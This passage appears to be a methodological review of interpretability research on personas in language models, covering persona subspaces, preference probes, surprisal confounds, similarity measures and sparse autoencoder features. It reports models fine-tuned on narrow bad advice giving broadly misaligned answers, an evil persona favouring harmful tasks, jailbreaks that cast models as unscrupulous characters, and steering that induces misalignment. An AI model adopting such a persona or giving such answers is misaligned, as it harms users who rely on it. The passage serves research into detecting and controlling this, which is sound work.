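| Contrast | Average overlap between domains | Approximate angle between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 | 45° |
| Style | 0.801 | 25° |
| Topic | 0.455 | 50° |

Style has the highest overlap with itself across domains. An earlier version of the study exaggerated this overlap by using the same formal-casual pair in every domain, but style still had the highest overlap after Nadaf replaced that pair with 12 varied ones. Nadaf points out that the comparison cannot show whether persona is a kind of style. Formal writing looks much the same in medicine and in code, so a style subspace would be stable across domains whatever its relation to persona.

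A better question is whether the persona directions lie inside the style directions. Nadaf merged the four domains into a core of eight directions for each contrast and measured the overlap between cores. Persona overlapped with style by 0.182 and with topic by 0.097, both below the 0.30 limit that Nadaf had set in advance for treating persona as a separate object. A permutation test adds little, because four domains allow only 70 ways of reassigning the labels, so p cannot fall much below 0.014. The case for treating persona as separate therefore depends on the size of the overlap and on accepting 0.30 as a reasonable limit.

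The remaining overlap with style (0.182) cannot come from the words in the answers, since those were identical. The style subspace captures how the activations change when the prompt describes a formal writer and the text stays the same. The overlap therefore probably means that the network predicts a somewhat different style for reckless writers than for cautious ones.

The hash covers only the answer, and Nadaf states that the prompts were still different token sequences. Nadaf recorded the remaining gap in length but did not claim to have removed its effect. Words like "reckless" and "harmful" suit all four domains, so part of the shared core could come from the prompts' vocabulary. One could check this by attaching the same descriptions to somebody else, for instance by saying that the writer's *rival* gives reckless guidance. This would keep nearly the same vocabulary without describing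 the speaker as reckless.

Interventions give some evidence that the directions do more than store words. When Nadaf trained the model on narrow bad advice, a judge model rated 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions as misaligned. Removing the persona directions from the activations throughout training lowered this rate to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the model before this training raised the rate from 0.0% to as much as 45.4%.

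The second result is harder to interpret because adding a trace of a prompt about reckless guidance might have much the same effect as adding the prompt itself. The first is stronger evidence because the bad advice came without any such prompt. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so Nadaf cannot rule out that the intervention removed its ability to write as a bad character.

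Holding the continuation fixed can yield many measurements but few independent observations. Nadaf counts a question with all its paraphrases and samples as one observation, so 5,200 generated answers in one test count as eight observations. By the same logic, the 288 difference vectors behind each subspace count as 12 observations, because they come from 12 questions, each measured at 24 layers. To test paired differences, Nadaf flips each sign at random 10,000 times and counts how often the average is at least as large as the real one. This test suits the design because the signs would be arbitrary if the prompts had no effect. Without an equivalence margin, a non-significant result would still not establish that the two conditions are the same.

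### Harmful answers under an evil persona

Holding the reply fixed can also show whether the same direction responds differently when the speaker changes. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied this with a preference direction in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, recorded which task each model chose to do, and gave each task a score, fitted to best explain the choices. They then trained a linear probe, using no data with persona prompts, to predict the scores from the activation at the end of the user's message. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

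Gilg and colleagues next took 500 harmful requests from a safety benchmark and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. They put a compliant answer to each request in the model's turn (*prefilling*, which works like teacher forcing). They then applied the probe at the end of that turn, first without a persona prompt and then with an evil one. For comparison, they trained a second probe on vectors from a text encoder, a separate model that summarises a text's content and does not play the persona. The table gives the average score of the harmful answers minus that of the harmless ones in Gemma.

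| Probe | Default Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| On Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| On the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Each answer is the same under both prompts, so its wording alone cannot explain why its score changes, as with the topic-matched statements about Darwin. The probe scored harmless answers higher under the Assistant and harmful ones higher under the evil persona, while the encoder scored harmless answers higher under both. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the preference direction reflects how the current persona values a task rather than what the task is.

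The probes' results differ less than their signs alone would indicate. The encoder's gap also shrank by 69%, so the text of the conversation can explain a large shift toward harmful answers, though not the reversal. In another test, on true and false statements, the encoder's score did reverse when the prompt ordered the model to lie, so a reversal does not require a model with preferences of its own. The reversal on harm appeared only in Gemma, at the end of the model's turn. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, the gap narrowed without changing sign.

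To check whether any persona prompt would have the same effect, Gilg and colleagues tested a character called Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences and wants to do work that honours its inner life. Aura narrowed the gap between harmless and harmful tasks in every case but never reversed it. Some of the narrowing under the evil persona may therefore be a general effect of adding a persona prompt. Aura is a better baseline than the default Assistant for measuring the effect specific to evil, because the default has no persona prompt.

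A tighter test changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography. The persona was fascinated by TED talks on AI in one version and found them painfully dull in the other. Both versions mention the topic, so the mention alone cannot explain a difference between them. The probe ranked the task on the chosen topic first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen. This is better evidence than the reversal because almost all of the prompt stayed the same and the result holds in both models. But a text encoder might also connect the sentence with the task, so a text-only baseline is just as important here.

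Other results suggest that the personas partly share a way of representing preferences. The probe predicted the evil persona's choices with a correlation of 0.24, although that persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's. Averaged over six personas, Gemma chose the first task about 95% of the time when the direction was added to that task's tokens and subtracted from the other's, and about 5% of the time when the signs were reversed. The same steering had no comparable effect in Qwen. The shared direction does not amount to one agent with fixed aims behind every persona, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of one.

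The reversal may also have a simpler explanation. The evil persona would write a harmful answer and the Assistant would refuse to, so the prompt changes how expected each answer is as well as how much the persona would like it.

### When the text suits one speaker better

The *surprise* of a token is

$$
S_t = -\log p(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})
$$

A token's surprisal is near zero when the network gave it a probability close to 1, and large when the network gave it a low probability. Teacher forcing keeps the tokens the same under both prompts, but their surprisal still differs. For example, "Ahoy" as an opening word has much higher surprisal under an accountant prompt than under a captain prompt.

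G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, measured the difference in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model generated answers to a question about what it thinks about when it looks at the stars, in the personas of a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. G. then ran the same answers through the model behind a plain assistant prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprise was two to three times as high behind the assistant prompt as behind the original persona prompt. The gap had narrowed considerably by token 80. G. suggests that the model starts from the Assistant and moves toward the pirate as the text provides evidence of one.

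When the captain's answer is held fixed, part of the difference near its start may arise because the text is unlikely after the accountant prompt. Later, the text may have revealed the captain even after the accountant prompt, which would shrink a real speaker effect. An average over all tokens combines these two effects. Xu reports a related problem, that later tokens drift increasingly under teacher forcing.

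Surprise can confound comparisons of activations because the activations represent it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, grouped a Llama model's activations by how surprising the latest token was and found that the group averages followed an orderly curve. Pushing the activations toward the high-surprise end made the model less certain of the next token. A difference in activations between two prompts can therefore include a surprise component that affects the network, even if neither speaker has a distinctive belief or goal.

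That component is difficult to remove because there may be no single "surprise direction" to subtract from every persona comparison. In one test, G. and Lindsey replaced the Llama model's own turns in a conversation with turns from a smaller Qwen model, keeping the format the same. The directions for surprise and uncertainty on the Qwen text were nearly orthogonal to those on Llama's own text.

Surprise could contribute to both of the main results above. A neutral prompt probably makes Qwen write cautious answers, which are unexpected from a reckless writer in medicine, finance, sports and code. A general response to unexpected text would then appear in all four of Nadaf's persona subspaces. Adding surprise alone to a model's activations seems unlikely to make the model misaligned, so surprise probably does not account for the whole subspace. In Gemma, an evil persona changes the expected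 answer from harmless to harmful, and the probe's score changes in the same direction. The score reversed only after a prefilled answer, which suggests that surprise played a part. But on true and false statements, a lying persona also reversed the score at the user's message, where there was no answer to cause surprise.

#### A crossed design

To avoid relying on one text, G. and Lindsey had eight personas write, then ran the model on every persona's text after each of the eight prompts. The model's uncertainty was lowest when the writing persona matched the prompt, and lowest of all when both were the default Assistant. The same design can separate the effect of surprise from the effect of the speaker.

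Suppose the reading along some direction equals the speaker's number plus the average surprise. If the speaker's number is 5 for the captain and 3 for the accountant, the true speaker effect is 2.

| Who wrote the fixed text | Surprise behind captain prompt | Surprise behind accountant prompt | Reading behind captain prompt | Reading behind accountant prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
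| Captain | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Accountant | 3 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Same model, neutral prompt | 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| A different model | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The captain's text alone would suggest that the speaker makes no difference, while the accountant's text would double the effect. Their average is correct here because the surprise gaps are equal and opposite. With unequal gaps, a researcher can fit

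$$
D_q = s + \gamma\left(S_{\text{captain},q} - S_{\text{accountant},q}\right)
$$

where $D_q$ is the difference on text $q$, $s$ is the speaker effect and $\gamma$ is the effect of one unit of surprise. The fitted difference at zero gap is the estimate of $s$. All four rows of the table give $s=2$ and $\gamma=1$. The surprise values require no extra runs, since the network computes the probabilities anyway.

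Text from a neutral prompt is closer to some personas than to others. In G.'s study, the default Assistant gave an average probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's short summaries and 0.05 to having written the pirate's. An accountant is probably closer to the librarian than the captain is, so a neutral answer will suit the accountant better. Nadaf's method of generating one neutral answer is a good start, but a comparison of distant personas also needs text from each persona and text from neither.

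The text from neither persona can be human writing or another model's answers. The network would probably not have written such text in either role, though it may fit one role better than the other. G. and Lindsey warn that a model may behave differently after a prefilled answer than it normally would. This problem does not arise when the captain's own text follows the captain prompt, because the activations are the same as when the captain wrote it, apart from small numerical errors. The crossed design therefore includes the activations each persona has when writing its own answers.

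Adjusting for surprise can also remove too much. Expecting a captain to use a captain's words may be part of how the network represents a captain, just as style may be part of a persona. If the difference disappears when the surprise gap is zero, the network might have no representation of the speaker beyond those expectations, or it might represent the speaker mainly through them. The table of differences for each text is therefore more informative than the adjusted value alone.

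### Similarity due to the shared text

Identical text can also make two personas look alike. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods for comparing networks, defines representational similarity as a comparison of activations on the same inputs. This is sensible for comparing networks, but the shared inputs give the activations a common structure. Two words with similar input vectors are likely to have similar activations in the early layers of almost any network.

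Cui, Kumar and colleagues showed how misleading this can be in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022). They used *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which measures how similar each pair of inputs is inside each network, then compares the two resulting tables of similarities. A score of 1 means that the tables match. Cui and colleagues made two unrelated networks by adding random noise to all the parameters of an image network, separately for each. The first layers of these networks scored 0.99 on 20 images, while a trained network and a version of it trained further on a related task scored only 0.95.

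Their correction subtracts the part of each table that the inputs already explain:

$$
K_{\text{corrected}} = K - \hat\alpha K_0
$$

Here $K$ is the table of similarities inside the network, $K_0$ is the same table for the raw inputs, and $\hat\alpha$ is the scaling factor for $K_0$ that best fits $K$. After correction, the related networks scored higher than the scrambled ones, as expected (0.72 versus 0.43).

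The runs in a persona comparison share even more than their inputs, because the same network processes the same reply with the same weights. This large overlap can keep the cosine near 1 even if the speakers differ, as in the example with nautical words.

CKA also cannot detect a shift that is the same for every token, because it subtracts the average activation over all inputs before comparing. If the captain prompt shifts every token of the reply by the same vector, the score is exactly 1, even though the average difference $\delta$ measures this shift. CKA can detect whether a persona changes the relations between tokens, but a high score does not show that the prompts have the same effect.

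The correction by Cui and colleagues only partly solves the problem for persona studies. They tested how often corrected and ordinary CKA could distinguish related image networks from scrambled ones. In the fourth of eight blocks, corrected CKA identified all the related pairs, while ordinary CKA identified none or 28%, depending on how the networks were scrambled. From the fifth block onward, both identified almost none. Persona studies often use middle layers, where input similarity may explain less, so the correction may help less. The correction also does not restore a constant shift that CKA has removed.

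A baseline from the same text is easier to interpret. The researcher can run the same reply after two paraphrases of the captain prompt and after a placebo prompt, computing the same similarity score each time. If the cosine is 0.995 between the two captain prompts and 0.98 between the captain and accountant prompts, changing the persona has a larger effect than rewording the prompt. If the cosine between the two captain prompts is also 0.98, the comparison gives no evidence of an effect specific to the persona. In either case, a high cosine alone does not show that the network works the same way for both personas.

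### Effects that work through the choice of words

A prompt that gives the model a captain persona can change the activations directly, through attention to the prompt, and indirectly, by changing the words the model writes and then processes. Holding the reply fixed removes the indirect effect, so the comparison measures only the direct one.

Holding the continuation fixed may exclude some differences that belong to the speaker. Suppose the captain, left to write freely, would tell a story about a storm and, while telling it, work out how long an egg takes to boil in a rolling galley. A fixed list of instructions gives the network no reason to make that calculation, so the activations could be nearly the same under both prompts. The comparison would be correct to find no difference on the list, but it would not test how the captain reasons when telling the story.

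Fixed text can also interrupt a plan. G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct requests such as "Think of a food" and found that it usually settled on one topic before writing anything. When they started its answer with a different topic, such as haggis, the model was less certain of its words throughout the rest of the answer than when the user had asked about haggis. When instructed to report such prefills, the model reliably detected short ones in five of the eight subject areas, giving a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that someone else had started its answer. A researcher who gives the captain persona the accountant's text may therefore measure the network's response to an interrupted plan instead of the captain's plan.

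Measuring at the last token before the answer avoids this problem, because the model has not yet been given any answer text that it did not generate. However, the two prompts still differ at that point, and a plan that develops only during writing will not be visible. To study such plans, a researcher can fix a short opening that both personas would plausibly use, such as "Put the egg in", then let each continue freely. The activations on the shared opening show whether the network already processes identical words differently, and the continuations show whether the personas then behave differently.

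The researcher can also compare the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts at each token of the fixed reply. If the captain prompt makes "galley" likely and the accountant prompt makes "saucepan" likely, the prompts affect what the model would write next, even though the fixed reply continues with the same word both times. Matching probabilities would not establish that the network works the same way under both prompts, since Klabunde and colleagues note that similar outputs can come from different internal representations.

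## How feature dictionaries behave when the context changes

Even when researchers hold the reply fixed, they have thousands of raw numbers per token to compare. Many therefore use a feature dictionary to convert the activations under each prompt into a list of active features, then compare the lists. For example, a "ship" feature might be active under the captain prompt, a "tax" feature under the accountant prompt, and a "minutes" feature under both. These lists are much easier to read than a difference vector, but the dictionary adds its own errors. A feature can become inactive even though the network still represents the concept, or stay active while its meaning changes.

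### How a feature switches off

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation $h$ into feature strengths $z$, then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$
a = W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(a), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}
$$

Each entry of $a$ is the raw score of one feature. The function $\sigma$ sets most scores to zero, and the ones that remain are the feature strengths. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat h$ is a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant. Training minimises

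$$
\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \alpha R(z)
$$

where $R$ is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Some designs need no penalty because $\sigma$ already limits how many features can be active. The part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild, $h-\hat h$, appears in no list of features.

The designs differ mainly in $\sigma$. A ReLU dictionary sets negative scores to zero. A JumpReLU dictionary gives each feature its own threshold and sets every score below it to zero. A TopK dictionary keeps the $k$ highest scores at each token and sets the rest to zero.

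A threshold can turn a small shift into a large difference. Suppose a "minutes" feature has a threshold of 2, and any raw score below that becomes a strength of zero. If its raw score at the word "nine" is 2.1 after the accountant prompt and 1.9 after the captain prompt, the scores differ by less than 10%, but the strengths are 2.1 and 0. Counting how often the feature is active doesn't solve this. If the scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.1, the feature is active in 84% of the accountant's answers and 16% of the captain's. Thresholds can also hide a difference, since scores of 0.2 and 1.8 both become zero.

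A fixed limit on active features can switch off a feature whose score hasn't moved at all. Here is a TopK dictionary with $k=3$:

| Feature | Raw score, accountant prompt | Strength | Raw score, captain prompt | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Boiling water | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Minutes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Ship | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The captain prompt raises "ship" from 1 to 4, which pushes "minutes" out of the top three. A researcher who saw only the strengths might conclude that the captain doesn't keep track of time. Real dictionaries allow more features per token, often 64, but the weakest features on the list are displaced in the same way. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) point out in *Beyond a Bag of Features* that a dictionary with a fixed limit can't add a new feature to a description without removing an old one.

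### Different training runs, different features

Before asking whether a feature belongs to the captain, one should know whether it would also appear in another dictionary for the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and once the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

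By this standard, two dictionaries of 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, compared with 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M, whose dictionaries had about 33,000 features. The share of features with a match rose slowly with more runs. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one still appeared in none of the other eight. ReLU dictionaries overlapped more than TopK ones.

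Some of the unmatched features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description predicted its activity well. Its nearest partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words. So a dictionary may lack a meaningful "talks like a sailor" feature by chance, in which case the feature's absence from both personas' lists is no evidence that the personas are alike.

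Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared in other runs, counting a match when the cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With more training, the unstable share levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens.

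The unstable features were active on fewer tokens (0.18% on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones) and mostly responded to surface forms. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions and in 11.3% of those for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues also removed features from the rebuilt activations, which they then passed back into GPT-2. Removing unstable features hurt its predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

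This is a problem for persona studies because a character's voice consists of rare surface forms. The janitor persona in the study by Danilov and colleagues writes "lookin" for "looking", and a sea captain persona would drop more letters. Features that respond to such spellings are probably among the least reproducible in the dictionary, although they may separate the personas very well.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of one run's unstable features span nearly the same region of activation space as those of other runs. They suggest that each run often picks a different set of axes for that region. Two surveyors can similarly map the same town with grids laid at different angles. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial activations built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained on these activations recovered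 the other 80 directions almost perfectly, but a feature for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This result shows that shared planes can cause instability, but not that they cause all of it in real models.

#### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

One might hope that a dictionary which rebuilds the activations accurately has also found the right features. Results from October 2026 suggest otherwise. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They used the same strict matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. These are the results for two designs on Gemma 2 2B, where BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies the limit across a batch of tokens:

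| Training tokens | Features matched, BatchTopK | Features matched, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference at 5 million tokens and generally very close to it from 25 million. The small dictionaries had learned something related, since at 5 million tokens the two pairings already gave the same partner for 66.6% of the BatchTopK features. But most of these partners pointed in noticeably different directions.

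The match between independent runs may be even lower. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely among thousands of features unless both dictionaries started from the same random weights.

A convincing description of a feature does not guarantee that the feature reflects something the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, automatic descriptions could still score highly. Testing reproducibility did reveal the problem, because almost none of the features were stable.

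### One dictionary, different contexts

Using a single dictionary for both personas avoids the differences between runs, but the same concept can still activate different features in different sentences. Bolik and colleagues tested this with phrases such as "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is as much a shovel as any other, so the features active at the word "shovel" should stay active when "yellow" comes before it, perhaps joined by a few for the colour. They took 200 nouns with five adjectives each, placed them in the frame "This is a …", and recorded the features at the noun alone. If $F_0$ is the set of features active without adjectives and $F_k$ the set with $k$ adjectives, the share lost is

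$$
\frac{|F_0 \setminus F_k|}{|F_0|}
$$

This share was typically between 20% and 60%. It grew with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. The main results come from a small model, Gemma 3 270M, but the pattern was similar in models of up to 27 billion parameters and with several dictionary designs.

In middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer of the same run. Around 80% of these had a raw score near zero at the noun, and few had a clearly negative one. Bolik and colleagues conclude that the adjective usually removes a feature's activation without actively suppressing it. For JumpReLU dictionaries, though, "near zero" means anywhere between minus the threshold and the threshold. That range includes both a score of exactly zero and a score just below the threshold, as in the "minutes" example, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how often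 the concept was still there.

In artificial data made by adding known directions together, sufficiently wide sparse autoencoder dictionaries kept nearly all of the expected features when two concepts appeared at once, so the loss is not inevitable with this method. Real activations evidently do not add up so neatly. One known problem is *absorption*, in which a specific feature such as "yellow shovel" activates in place of the general one. It is probably not the main cause here, since dictionaries designed to reduce absorption lost features at similar rates.

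A persona prompt is usually much further from the word "egg" than an adjective is, so it may have a smaller effect at that word. Still, if one harmless adjective can switch off a fifth or more of a noun's features, a 20% difference between the captain's and the accountant's features at "egg" is weak evidence of a persona effect by itself. To interpret that difference, the researcher needs to know how many features change when the captain prompt is reworded without changing the persona.

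#### The same feature with a different meaning

The opposite problem is a feature that stays active while its meaning changes. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied *dense* features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. Many come in pairs that point in opposite directions, so each pair describes a position along one line.

Some of these feature pairs seem to track whatever the current text is about. In one text, one member of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features were active on healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B toward each member of a pair and asked a judge model which member's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best to steering, the judge was unsure in 2 to 5% of cases when the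 examples came from the same text and in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts.

Sun and colleagues can't rule out that such a pair represents an abstract property with a fixed meaning that nobody has been able to name. In either case, a label based on one set of texts may not apply to another. For example, a feature that is active throughout the captain's story could be labeled "sea captain" but be just as active on deductible expenses in the accountant's answer. The study would then report a captain feature in the accountant, or a feature that both personas "share".

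Other dense features track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. These features will also differ between a captain persona that writes one long paragraph and an accountant persona that writes a numbered list, regardless of how the model represents the speaker.

### From web pages to chat

A dictionary learns its features from a particular body of text, and persona studies often apply it to different text. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a TopK dictionary of 2.1 million features on activations from the base version of GPT-4o as the model processed pre-training documents. They then applied the dictionary to chat conversations with later versions of the model. They reasoned that the representations behind broad changes in behaviour probably form during pre-training.

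"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" applied a feature dictionary to fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, and the dictionary transferred well for the purpose of finding features that control misaligned behaviour. The paper fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in narrow fields, such as car maintenance, and listed the features whose average activity on 44 test prompts rose most. It then steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misaligned behaviour most strongly. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main set of experiments.

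The feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in web documents, and on offensive passages and jailbreaks in chat. Many of the jailbreaks included instructions for the model to play an unscrupulous character. Both sets of examples plausibly involve a toxic speaker, and the steering results support that interpretation.

This case was easier than a typical persona comparison for two reasons. First, Wang and colleagues ran both models on the same prompts, so if the dictionary fit chat text poorly, that would have affected both models similarly. When a captain persona and an accountant persona each write their own answers, the dictionary can fit one persona's text worse than the other's. Second, the fine-tuning was brief. Wang and colleagues expect that longer training could change the model's representations enough to require other tools, such as dictionaries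 trained jointly on both versions of a model.

A dictionary trained on the base model may also lack features for what the model learned later, such as any new representation of the Assistant created by assistant training. Transfer can fail in the other direction too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a "refusal" feature that researchers identified on chat data did not carry over to web text.

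### The Assistant, four personas and some story characters

An August 2026 study by Danilov and colleagues shows how these problems affect a persona comparison. It compared three settings in Gemma 3 4B. In the Assistant setting, the model answered as usual. In the role-play setting, it played a janitor at a CD store, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog. In the story setting, it wrote about characters of its own.

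Danilov and colleagues wrote 100 everyday messages for the Assistant and the personas and turned each into 75 versions, one for each combination of 25 emotions and three targets (the model, the user or somebody else). This gave 7,500 Assistant samples and 30,000 role-play samples. Another 5,000 samples were requests for a story in which a character expresses one of the emotions. Each of the 42,500 samples came with a 50-token response.

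They read the features at three of the model's 34 layers (9, 17 and 22) and only at certain tokens. One group was the five tokens between the user's turn and the model's. The other was the word "you" in the user's message and "I" in the response. This avoids averaging over a whole answer. They then applied three filters:

1. A feature had to be active in at least 40% of samples at a turn-boundary token, or 60% for "you" and "I".
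2. It could not be active about equally often in all six categories (the Assistant, each of the four personas and stories).
3. At the turn boundary, it had to remain active after a rewording of the instruction.

Finally, they steered with each remaining feature and kept those with a consistent effect on the output. This left 108 of 11,755 features at one layer, 225 of 31,357 at another and 196 of 26,364 at the third.

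Danilov and colleagues counted a feature as present in a setting if its average activity there was at least half of its highest average in any setting. Leaving out features tied to "you", which the story requests had no equivalent for, they found these overlaps:

| Features present in both | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and role-play | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Role-play and stories | 7 | 14 | 7 |
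| Assistant and stories | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that story characters lack the core Assistant features that the personas keep. In a separate count, they found 24, 20 and 9 features shared by the Assistant and all four personas. They interpret this as a sign that the speakers' features overlap less in deeper layers.

#### What the evenness filter removes

The overlaps look like a measure of how much the speakers have in common, but the second filter has already removed most of what they could have in common. It uses the *entropy* of a feature's activity across the six categories. If $p_c$ is category $c$'s share of the total, after adding up how often the feature is active in each category, the score is

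$$
H = -\frac{1}{\ln 6}\sum_{c=1}^{6} p_c \ln p_c
$$

A feature that is active equally often everywhere scores 1, and the filter discards everything above 0.95. Consider four possible features:

| Assistant | Each persona | Stories | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | Discarded |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.90 | Kept |
| 100% | 50% | 100% | 0.97 | Discarded |
| 100% | 25% | 100% | 0.87 | Kept |

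A feature common to the Assistant and stories therefore survives the filter only if at least some personas use it much less. The overlap at layer 9 would still be 1 feature if the Assistant and the story characters also shared a thousand features with every persona. The filter suits Danilov and colleagues' search for differences, but the counts can't show whether the speakers are mostly the same or mostly different, because the filter removes the features needed to tell.

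The filter also measures only how often a feature is active. A feature active in every sample would score 1 and be removed, even if it were five times as strong for the robot as for the teacher.

The contrast between 30 and 1 is somewhat informative, since features shared by only the Assistant and stories could also have survived. But it may come from differences in the user's message rather than the speaker, which would be a simpler explanation. In two thirds of the messages, the Assistant and the personas answered the same user text, while the story samples had a different kind of request. For example, one feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every persona, but hardly ever in stories. In the Assistant and persona samples, the user had just expressed an emotion, while in the story samples the user had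 asked for a story. A fairer test would have a story character answer the same emotional message.

#### What the rewording test and steering add

The rewording test was most informative for stories. Danilov and colleagues first changed the instruction to "Tell a story", then dropped it and had the model continue a story already under way. About 60% of the features found only in stories still appeared with the new wording but not when there was no request. Without the continuation test, a researcher could have mistaken these for features of a story's narrator or characters.

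The milder role-play version changed "You are a dog named Poppy" to "Respond as a dog named Poppy", which keeps the word "dog". A "dog" feature that passes this test might therefore represent the speaker or only the word. The test excluded features tied to "you" and "I".

Danilov and colleagues also describe an "Immersive Simulation Mode", in which the model writes as a character instead of describing one. One of the mode's main features was active in 4.3% of Assistant samples, 45% of teacher samples, and at least 97.5% of samples for the janitor, robot and dog. In the printed examples, the janitor, the robot and sometimes the dog open with stage directions such as whirring or a wagging tail, while the teacher replies without any. The feature was also active in ordinary Assistant answers with a theatrical tone, so it may track theatrical writing more than playing a character.

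The steering results are stronger evidence than the counts. Steering with some features made the personas offer help like an assistant or describe themselves as an AI. Danilov and colleagues also steered with 50 random directions per layer, and 40% to 72% of these had effects consistent enough to pass the test used for the features. Passing it therefore means little, but none of the random directions produced Assistant-like behaviour. A better control would use random features from the dictionary, because those point in directions the network uses.

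The main pattern appeared again in Llama 3.1 8B with an independently trained dictionary. The Assistant and role-play shared between 27 and 45 features per layer, while the Assistant and stories shared at most 4. The pattern is therefore not specific to Gemma, but the replication used the same messages and filters, so it has the same limitation.

### Could the concepts be curved?

Some of this instability might come from how the network represents concepts rather than from a fault in the dictionary. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, point out that many concepts vary continuously. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for ages, temperatures and colours lie along smooth curves or surfaces, and those for the days of the week form a loop. Moving the activations from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" also changed the model's predictions smoothly.

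A dictionary made of straight directions can cover a curve in pieces, with each feature active on one stretch. If the curve represents age, one training run might learn features for ages 20 to 40 and 40 to 60, and another for 30 to 50 and 50 to 70. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different training runs can therefore give different but equally valid descriptions of the same curve. They also expect steering with a single feature to be unreliable, because it pushes the activation straight off the curve.

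The same could happen between personas. If the network represents how nautical a speaker is as a position on a curve, a retired captain and a serving one might activate different features even though they differ only in degree.

This is a good reason not to dismiss unstable features as noise. It fits the finding that features from different runs span similar regions, although that finding doesn't require curvature, since Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced it in an artificial example with a flat plane. It doesn't justify comparing individual features, however. If one concept occupies a whole group of features, the number of them that two personas share is little evidence of whether they share the concept.

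Bhalla and colleagues propose looking for such groups by checking which features tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other. Similar directions alone are not enough to identify a group. In practice the groups are untidy, because dictionaries often use several redundant features for one stretch of a curve and use some features for more than one concept.

### Checks for a persona comparison

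The cheapest check is to measure separately for each persona how much of the activations the dictionary fails to rebuild. For persona $p$, the unexplained share is

$$
E_p = \frac{\sum_{i \in p}\|h_i-\hat h_i\|^2}{\sum_{i \in p}\|h_i-\bar h_p\|^2}
$$

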